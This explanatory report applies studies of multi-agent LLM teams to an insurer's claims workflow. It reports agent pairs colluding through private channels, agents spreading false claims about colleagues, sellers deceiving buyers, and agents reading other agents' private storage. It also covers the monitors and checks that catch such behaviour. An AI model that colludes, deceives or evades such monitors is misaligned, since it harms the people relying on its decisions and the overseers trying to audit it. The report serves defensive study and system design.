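A team can also fall short through incompetence, so a second measure compares the colluding agents' regret with that of the other agents. An agent's regret is the extra reward it could have earned by changing only its own choice. The colluding group's advantage is the other agents' average regret minus the group's average regret. If two colluding agents have regrets of 1 and 3 and the other four average 5, the advantage is 3. Separately, a language model rates the messages for collusion from 0 to 5.

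Nakamura and colleagues ran 19 models on the software task. In one condition, two randomly chosen agents had a private channel as well as the public one, with no hint that they should collude. In another, the researchers also told the pair to maximize its joint reward. The table compares each condition with a team that had only the public channel.

| Change from the public-only team | Private channel alone | Private channel and instruction to favor the pair |
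|---|---|---|
| Models in which the pair's advantage rose | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models in which the message rating rose by at least one point | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

Nakamura and colleagues' statistics don't support their conclusion that most models tend to collude when they get a private channel. Chance alone would raise the pair's advantage in about half the models. The average increase was 0.31, with a 95% interval from −0.52 to 1.19, so there may have been no effect. Message ratings rose by 0.51 points, a clear but small increase.

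Even the change in messages may be harmless. In one example from the condition without instructions to collude, an agent claims a poster task and asks its partner to choose another to "avoid duplicates", as good colleagues do.

GPT-4.1 mini was a possible exception. In a longer test of 50 problems, the private channel raised the pair's advantage by 2.18 (95% interval 0.07 to 4.30). The researchers chose that model because its first result was high, so the test needs repeating with other models.

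### Planning to collude and doing it

Agents that planned to collude often failed to benefit. Pairs running on Kimi K2 discussed joint plans when told to, but then passed up better options. Nakamura and colleagues call this "collusion on paper". Letting the pairs act before the other agents didn't help much. Kimi K2 pairs also gained less advantage from instructions that urged deception than from a simple instruction to maximize the pair's reward.

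Persuasion could also backfire on the colluding agents. In one case, when they claimed authority over the others, their regret rose to as much as 2.65 times its usual level because both went for the same attractive task. Presenting bad options to the others as helpful advice worked more consistently.

A pair of agents can also gain an advantage while their messages look innocent. An insurer that reads only messages will investigate agents that did no harm and miss some that did. It needs to compare suspicious messages with the decisions that followed.

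### Network shape and position

Removing communication links doesn't always make collusion harder. In the software task, teams in which every agent could talk to every other had lower regret and were less affected by the private channel than teams with fewer links. The extra links may let honest agents coordinate better and check what they hear.

In the meeting task, some agents made false claims, such as saying that a colleague was away all week. When several agents told the same lie about one colleague, belief in it rose roughly in proportion to the number of liars in most networks. When each liar chose a different colleague, belief often stayed low in fully linked teams and in hubs, where every agent was at most two steps from any other. A long chain gives agents fewer ways to check a claim. These tests used only GPT-4.1 mini and five random starting points.

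Which agents collude can matter more than how many links they have. In the hospital task, normal teams had an overall regret of about 0.04 to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. When groups told to harm the team included the agent that distributed supplies, regret rose to 0.16 to 0.30. When they did not include that agent, regret was 0.13 to 0.20 for groups running on GPT models and 0.07 for a group running on Kimi K2. In the claims team, the document reader may have similar power because all the other agents rely on its facts.

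### How realistic the tests are

The private channel in Colosseum is realistic because it resembles an ordinary link between two specialists. Colosseum also tells two agents that they belong to a "secret coalition" and should favor the pair, which is less realistic. That instruction might represent an attack or a supplier's hidden instructions, but not normal use.

The tests also leave out the conditions in which theory predicts the most collusion. The agents don't meet again on later tasks, so they can't build trust or punish one another. Most teams use a single model. The private channel gives the pair both secrecy and more room to talk, so the tests can't separate the two effects. A comparison with a second public channel would have helped separate them.

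An insurer rarely knows the best decision or which agents might be colluding, but it can check for overpayments using past claims whose correct payments it knows. If a new link between the estimator and the fraud checker makes overpayments more common, the insurer has a reason to remove the link, whether or not the agents intended to collude.

### What each remedy costs

| Remedy | Evidence that it limits collusion | Cost in decision quality |
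|---|---|---|
| No links between specialists | Strong in theory for bidders and for a checker and the agent it checks, but sellers coordinated without links | Agents miss useful facts; in the earlier booking example, the expected loss was half as high again without links |
| Public channels only | Lower message ratings, but no clear change in actions | Every agent reads more irrelevant text |
| A monitor on private channels | Reduced a colluding pair's advantage from 3.80 to 0.42 | May discourage useful division of work |
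| Checking claims against a trusted record | Reduced belief in a false claim from 8 of 40 cases to none | Small if the record is right |
| Mixed models | Weak for different language models, stronger for different types of algorithm | Agents may misread one another |
| Changed rewards | Reduced deception in a simulated market, but not yet tested on collusion | Agents may become too cautious |

Of the possible remedies, removing every link between specialists would hurt the claims team's work the most, because it also stops the document reader from telling the estimator about the dishwasher. Public channels would let that message through, but they give everyone more to read, and irrelevant messages greatly hurt performance on Park and colleagues' tax problems. The insurer can avoid this by allowing a private link and sending a copy of each message to a monitor instead of the whole team.

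Nakamura and colleagues tested such a monitor on pairs of agents instructed to collude. The monitor posted a public notice whenever two agents privately agreed which tasks to take or avoid, even if the agreement harmed nobody. The insurer would need a narrower rule, such as flagging messages about referral amounts or how to influence another agent.

Mixing models can worsen performance even when it doesn't prevent collusion. Ann and colleagues found that teams of different models did worse when they read one another's full answers. A Q-learning agent disrupted coordination more, but it can't read an invoice. An insurer could get a similar effect by putting ordinary code at a point where two agents might otherwise collude, for instance to compare the estimate with a price list.

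The insurer should consider agents' rewards before restricting their links, because agents with no reason to collude can keep the links that are useful. It should avoid scoring a checker and the agent it checks on the same measure of speed. It could also require a deposit from outside suppliers. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-4o sellers that could misrepresent the quality of their goods. When sellers could back a claim with money that they would lose if a buyer proved it false, they deceived buyers less than when only ratings restrained them.

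The deposit has to be larger when cheating is less likely to be caught. If a repair company gains $500 from an inflated estimate and spot checks catch one in five, the deposit must exceed $2,500. A deposit that large could lead an honest company to estimate too low or refuse difficult jobs, so the insurer might do better to check more often. Catching half of the inflated estimates would reduce the necessary deposit to just over $1,000.

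Telling agents not to collude can also make them overcorrect. In Keppo and colleagues' tests, this instruction made two patient GPT-5-mini sellers drop their price from $2.31 to $1.04, far below the competitive price of $1.47 and barely above their $1.00 cost of supplying the product. An estimator with a similar instruction might stop sharing facts the team needs, so the insurer should test the wording on past claims and count underpayments as well as overpayments.

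## A claims team designed and tested from start to finish

Suppose the insurer builds its claims team and tries it on the burst-pipe claim. The document reader finds that the customer bought the dishwasher after the leak. The policy checker finds that the customer must pay the first $250 of any claim. The damage estimator prices the repairs at $4,200, and the fraud checker finds that the insurer already paid for part of the floor last year. The deciding agent needs all four facts to get the payment right, and each specialist has only one.

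The insurer can settle most of the design before it compares structures:

| Choice | For this team |
|---|---|
| Who answers | The head of household claims for payments and refusals, the claims officer for referred claims |
| Limit on tracing | At most eight earlier agent turns can influence a decision |
| Links between specialists | None; the estimator gives one figure with the dishwasher and one without, so it doesn't need the purchase date |
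| Reports | Facts with their sources first, then doubts, then any recommendation |
| Final decision | The deciding agent pays or refuses, and ordinary code sends claims above the referral amount to the officer |
| Log | Everything each agent received, as well as what it wrote |
| Storage | A private space for each agent, emptied after every claim |
| Rewards | No agent scores higher because claims close faster |

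That leaves the question of how the four facts should reach the deciding agent.

### The chance of a wrong decision

The calculation rests on invented inputs:

- The decision is wrong if any of the four facts is missing.
- Each time one agent passes a fact to another, the fact survives with probability 0.95.
- Each message has a 0.01 probability of adding a false claim that the deciding agent believes, and any such claim makes the decision wrong.
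- All these events are independent, and the agents make no other mistakes.

In a chain, the document reader's fact takes four hand-offs to reach the deciding agent, because it goes through the policy checker, the estimator and the fraud checker first. The policy checker's fact takes three, the estimator's two and the fraud checker's one, for a total of ten. Any of the chain's four messages could add a false claim.

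In a hub with one round of reports, there are four hand-offs and four messages.

On the shared board, all five agents, including the deciding agent, post three times before the decision. Each specialist repeats its fact in each post, so the deciding agent misses that fact only if all three hand-offs fail, which has a probability of 0.05³. But there are now 15 posts that could add a false claim.

The last option is a hub with read-back. After the first reports, ordinary code copies the fact from each specialist's form, or the blank if the fact is missing, and sends it back to that specialist alone. The specialist checks it and reports again, so each fact has two chances to arrive. The specialists send eight messages in total.

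| Structure | Chance of a right decision | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 0.95¹⁰ × 0.99⁴ = 0.5751 | 42.5% |
| Hub, one round | 0.95⁴ × 0.99⁴ = 0.7824 | 21.8% |
| Shared board, three rounds | (1 − 0.05³)⁴ × 0.99¹⁵ = 0.8596 | 14.0% |
| Hub with read-back | (1 − 0.05²)⁴ × 0.99⁸ = 0.9136 | 8.6% |

Nearly all the board's errors come from false claims, whereas the chain does badly because it loses facts. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) proves a similar result for a vote that agents pass along a chain. If no agent adds new evidence, each step multiplies the signal's strength by that step's reliability.

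A single agent with all four facts would never be wrong under these assumptions, because it has no messages to lose or misread. The calculation therefore can't show whether the insurer should use a team.

### Tracing an error in each structure

If the estimator's last post on the board contains a wrong figure, that post could reflect eight earlier posts by other agents, two from each of the other four. In the hub with read-back, the estimator's second report reflects only its first report and its own documents, so the investigator knows at once which agent to examine.

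The final decision's influence set contains 15 turns on the board and eight in the hub with read-back. By the counting method used earlier for larger teams, an investigator would have 90 possible hand-offs to check on the board and 12 in the hub.

These advantages depend on the read-back containing only that specialist's fact. If the deciding agent wrote the read-backs, it could mention that the fraud checker had doubts, and all the second reports could then reflect the fraud checker's opinion. Writing them would also take at least one more agent turn, which would put the team over its limit of eight. Using ordinary code to copy the facts avoids both problems.

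### Changing the assumptions

The ranking depends on two rates that the insurer doesn't yet know. The next table changes one at a time.

| Structure | Original assumptions | False claims at 0.001 per message | Facts survive each hand-off with probability 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 42.5% | 40.4% | 8.6% |
| Hub, one round | 21.8% | 18.9% | 5.8% |
| Shared board, three rounds | 14.0% | 1.5% | 14.0% |
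| Hub with read-back | 8.6% | 1.8% | 7.7% |

If false statements are ten times rarer, the board makes about 2.5 fewer wrong decisions per 1,000 claims than the hub with read-back. Accepting those extra errors seems reasonable because the hub's decisions are easier to trace. The two structures are equally accurate when about one message in 740 adds a false statement that the deciding agent believes.

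If hand-offs are very reliable, the one-round hub is best. Let *p* be the probability that a fact survives a hand-off and *f* the probability that a message adds a believed false claim. Read-back improves decisions when

(2 − p)(1 − f) > 1,

or, roughly, when hand-offs lose facts more often than messages add false claims.

Measured values of *p* vary widely. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) had models pass lists of 12 facts through six hand-offs. A strong model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, kept at least 97.3% of the facts, or about 99.5% per hand-off. A model with only 1.5 billion parameters kept 61% to 82%, depending on the message format, or about 92% to 97% per hand-off. The assumed 95% therefore looks pessimistic for a strong model, but Zeng's agents only had to copy facts from a list, whereas a claims specialist also has to recognize which facts matter.

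Zeng's strong model lost nothing when its instructions told it to convey every fact and copy numbers, names and codes exactly. The insurer should try that instruction before it adds a second round. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) also found that short one-time messages can work as well as questions and replies. It reports that models can struggle to use even a complete message, and read-back can't fix that problem.

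The assumption of independence matters too, because a specialist that left out a fact once may leave it out again for the same reason. If the second report recovers only half of the missing facts, the error rate of the hub with read-back rises from 8.6% to 16.6%. Making the specialist reopen the document instead of just rereading its first report helps. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, tested chains of eight agents that each played a game with hidden rules and left a 300-character note for the next. These chains learned less than a single agent with its full history. On the games where this gap was largest, writing each note from the full record instead of from the last note closed 70% to 82% of it.

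The calculation may also make the board look more reliable than it is. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) describes how agents repeat and endorse one another's unsupported claims until the errors become a false consensus. A claim that four agents repeat may be more convincing than the assumed 1% allows. But the calculation also ignores the agents' ability to correct one another.

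Under the original assumptions, no insurer should launch any of these teams, since even the best one gets 86 claims in 1,000 wrong. False statements cause most of those errors, so the insurer should next add a program that compares every reported fact with the page it cites. If the program catches nine in ten false statements, the error rate of the hub with read-back falls to the 1.8% in the table.

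### Measuring the two rates

The insurer can run the team on past claims to replace the invented probabilities with its own estimates. To estimate *p*, it marks the facts each decision depends on and counts how many reach the deciding agent. To estimate *f*, it can split each message into single statements and check each one, as *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) does with rules and a language model. It should check the statements against the original documents and count only the false ones that the deciding agent used.

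Rare errors take many messages to measure. If 300 messages contain no believed false claim, the true rate could still be about 1%. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 messages with no believed false claim.

### Four tests before launch

The sample sizes and pass marks in this table are suggestions, and the insurer should fix its own before it sees any results.

| Test | Procedure | Measure | Failing result |
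|---|---|---|---|
| One agent against the team | Run 500 past claims with known answers. Give one agent all four facts, then divide the facts among the team. Repeat with the original documents. | Right decisions in each condition | One agent with all the documents does better than the team |
| Planted faults | Plant one fault in each of 60 claims that the team decides correctly without it. Give the logs to someone who didn't build the system. | Faults for which that person finds the right agent and turn within one working day | Fewer than 54 of 60 |
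| Private against shared storage | Run 380 claims with a separate space for each agent, then with one space for all. Keep the instructions identical. | Right decisions, and reads of another agent's entries | Any such read when storage is private, or clearly better decisions when it is shared |
| One link at a time | Run 340 claims with the full structure, then again with one link removed. Repeat for each link. | Decisions that the link corrects and decisions that it spoils | The link brings no measurable improvement |

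The comparison with one agent comes first because it could make the other tests unnecessary. It also distinguishes the two losses that Park and colleagues measured, one from dividing the facts among agents and one from having to find them in documents. If the insurer's team shows a large loss even when given the facts directly, the problem is in the reports or the deciding agent. If the loss appears only with documents, the specialists are failing to find the facts. An insurer might still keep a team that fails this test if the agents need separate permissions, but it should know how many wrong decisions that separation causes.

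The storage test follows the method of Abrahamsson and colleagues. If decisions are better with shared storage, the designer should add an official link that carries whatever fact the agents were finding there.

### Choosing which faults to plant

Messages with a part missing may be more dangerous than lost or garbled ones. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted 15,882 faults in messages between agents doing web, office and programming tasks. Among the failures with complete records, 76.2% of those that followed a partly missing message gave no immediate sign of trouble. When the final evidence didn't arrive at all, every failure was visible at once. At least a third of the insurer's planted faults should therefore be missing fields, such as a report with no purchase date. The rest can be wrong values and out-of-date versions.

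Their results also support sending evidence straight to the deciding agent. Teams that sent evidence both directly and through a checking agent succeeded in 53.0% of the runs with faults, compared with 3.3% for a chain and 3.2% for a supervisor with one worker. Much of this advantage comes from the design of the experiment, because the faults never affected the direct copy. Still, an insurer that adds an agent to summarize the specialists' reports should keep the direct links between the specialists and the deciding agent.

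Every planted fault needs a matching run without it, since some decisions would have gone wrong anyway. The matching run can also help the investigator diagnose some faults, but not all. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) tested automated diagnosis on 275 records from five multi-agent systems. Fault-free records improved the detection of overfull contexts by up to 55 points, but they didn't help with faults that took judgment about meaning or policy. They probably wouldn't help with a wrong purchase date either.

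An investigator should also record what the agents could see after the fault. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that two runs can have the same fault and the same outcome even though the agent could have discovered the mistake in only one of them. If the deciding agent never received the invoice, its failure to notice a wrong date is little evidence of how carefully it checks.

*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool for this kind of test. It plants faults in agent messages, model calls and tool calls and keeps matching records of normal runs, but users have to compare the records themselves. The insurer should have a person do the tracing alongside any automated method, because the method that Chen and colleagues tested usually missed the exact step, even with full logs.

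Passing this test is only moderately reassuring. Finding 54 of 60 faults is consistent with a true success rate between about 80% and 95%, and planted faults are easier to trace than natural ones.

### What a single link contributes

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, developed a method for estimating how much each link contributes to a team's result. They block one link and leave the agents, instructions and other links unchanged. The team answers the same question five times with the link and five times without it. If Q is the average score, the link's contribution is

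Δ = Q(with the link) − Q(without the link).

Scores from five runs are often tied, so the method also checks whether blocking the link makes the answers less consistent. It measures inconsistency by the entropy H = −Σ p(c) ln p(c), where p(c) is the share of runs that gave answer *c*. The link's final score is

0.8 × max(0, Δ) + 0.2 × max(0, increase in H)/ln 5.

For example, suppose all five runs give the right answer with the link, but only three do without it, and the other two give the same wrong answer. Then Δ is 0.4, H rises from 0 to 0.673 when the link is removed, and the link scores about 0.40.

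Li and colleagues used these scores to decide what to remove from a team, then trained a small network to make the same choices for new questions without the repeated runs. They tested it on teams from four automatic design methods, using the model Qwen3-8B and six sets of mathematics, knowledge and programming questions. Removing about a quarter of the links and a fifth of the agents reduced computing by 20.1% to 25.6%. Average accuracy rose by 0.44 to 1.09 points, although it fell in seven of the 24 combinations of design method and question set. Removing links at random usually made accuracy worse.

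Most of the reduction in computing came from removing agents. When the researchers kept every agent but removed three quarters of the links, computing fell by only 5.3% and average accuracy rose by half a point. The links probably mattered so little because every agent could read the whole question. In the claims team, each specialist holds a fact that no other agent has, so removing links that freely would do serious harm.

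The scores for individual links are also noisy. Suppose a team is right 80% of the time whether or not it has a certain link. With five runs with the link and five without, the link would still have a positive Δ about 34% of the time. The method sets negative values to zero, so they can't offset the positive ones.

One of the paper's examples shows the danger. A team of agents had to work out how many apps someone had deleted, given that 15 apps had become 12. One agent used the number of files instead, two others accepted its mistake, and the team answered 47. When the researchers removed one of the agents that had accepted the mistake, the team correctly answered 3. But the agent that made the original mistake also got the question right this time, despite receiving the same input. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the two runs were independent and that comparing them doesn't prove the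 removal fixed the answer.

The method tests links one at a time, so it can also miss links that back each other up. If two links carry the same fact, blocking either one alone changes nothing, so both look useless even though removing both would lose the fact.

The four read-backs are the claims team's links most in doubt. Under the original assumptions, removing one would raise the error rate from 8.6% to 12.1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the insurer needs to run about 340 past claims with and without the read-back. If the measured effect is much smaller, hand-offs may be more reliable than assumed, or the specialist may be confirming its first report without checking. The insurer can also test pairs of read-backs, since there are only six.

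### What to watch after launch

The most important measure is still the share of wrong decisions, which the insurer can estimate by rechecking random claims against the original documents. If the team launches with an error rate of 1.8%, a monthly sample of 500 claims should contain about nine wrong decisions. Chance alone would produce 16 or more in about one month in 50, so 16 is a sensible threshold for stopping to investigate. This test isn't very sensitive, though, because even if the error rate doubled, the sample would reach the threshold in only about seven months out of ten.

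Other measures can give earlier warning:

- **Corrections after read-back.** If hand-offs lose 5% of facts, the second reports should restore something in about 18% of claims. A sudden drop could mean better first reports or careless second ones, and a few planted blanks will show which.
- **Facts that fail the source check.** A rise suggests that a specialist has started to misread documents or invent facts.
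- **Reads of another agent's entries.** With private storage there should be none.
- **Estimates just below the referral amount.** A growing cluster there may mean that the estimator has learned to avoid the officer.
- **The officer's blind decisions.** These show whether the officer still disagrees with the agents when their recommendation is hidden.

Some changes require new tests even if all these measures look normal:

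| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| A new model or model version | All four |
| New model settings, or a different company serving the same model | Private against shared storage, and one agent against the team |
| A new tool, cache or shared memory | Private against shared storage, and planted faults in the new component |
| Edited instructions | One agent against the team, and private against shared storage |
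| A new link, or a different agent reading a document | One agent against the team, planted faults, and one link at a time |
| A new kind of claim | One agent against the team, on claims of that kind |

The table includes a row on settings because Abrahamsson and colleagues found that small technical differences can matter. Agents running on GPT-5.4 mini read one another's entries in 22 of 30 usable runs with the reasoning setting at "none", and in seven of 28 at "low". Many runs were unusable in both conditions, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The researchers also sent the same 50 requests to this model through two services. OpenAI's own service always returned a single command, but OpenRouter, an intermediary, returned several commands at once for seven of the 50. The researchers' software would have rejected those seven responses.

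A better model won't necessarily repair a weak structure. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, switching to the structure with a direct copy of the evidence rescued 19.3% to 27.0% of failed runs, while switching models rescued 0.2% to 4.5%. Before upgrading its deciding agent because facts keep going missing, an insurer should check whether those facts reach the agent.

The insurer should also replace some of its test claims each time. If it keeps adjusting the instructions until the team passes on the same 500 claims, the team may get better at those claims without getting better at new ones.
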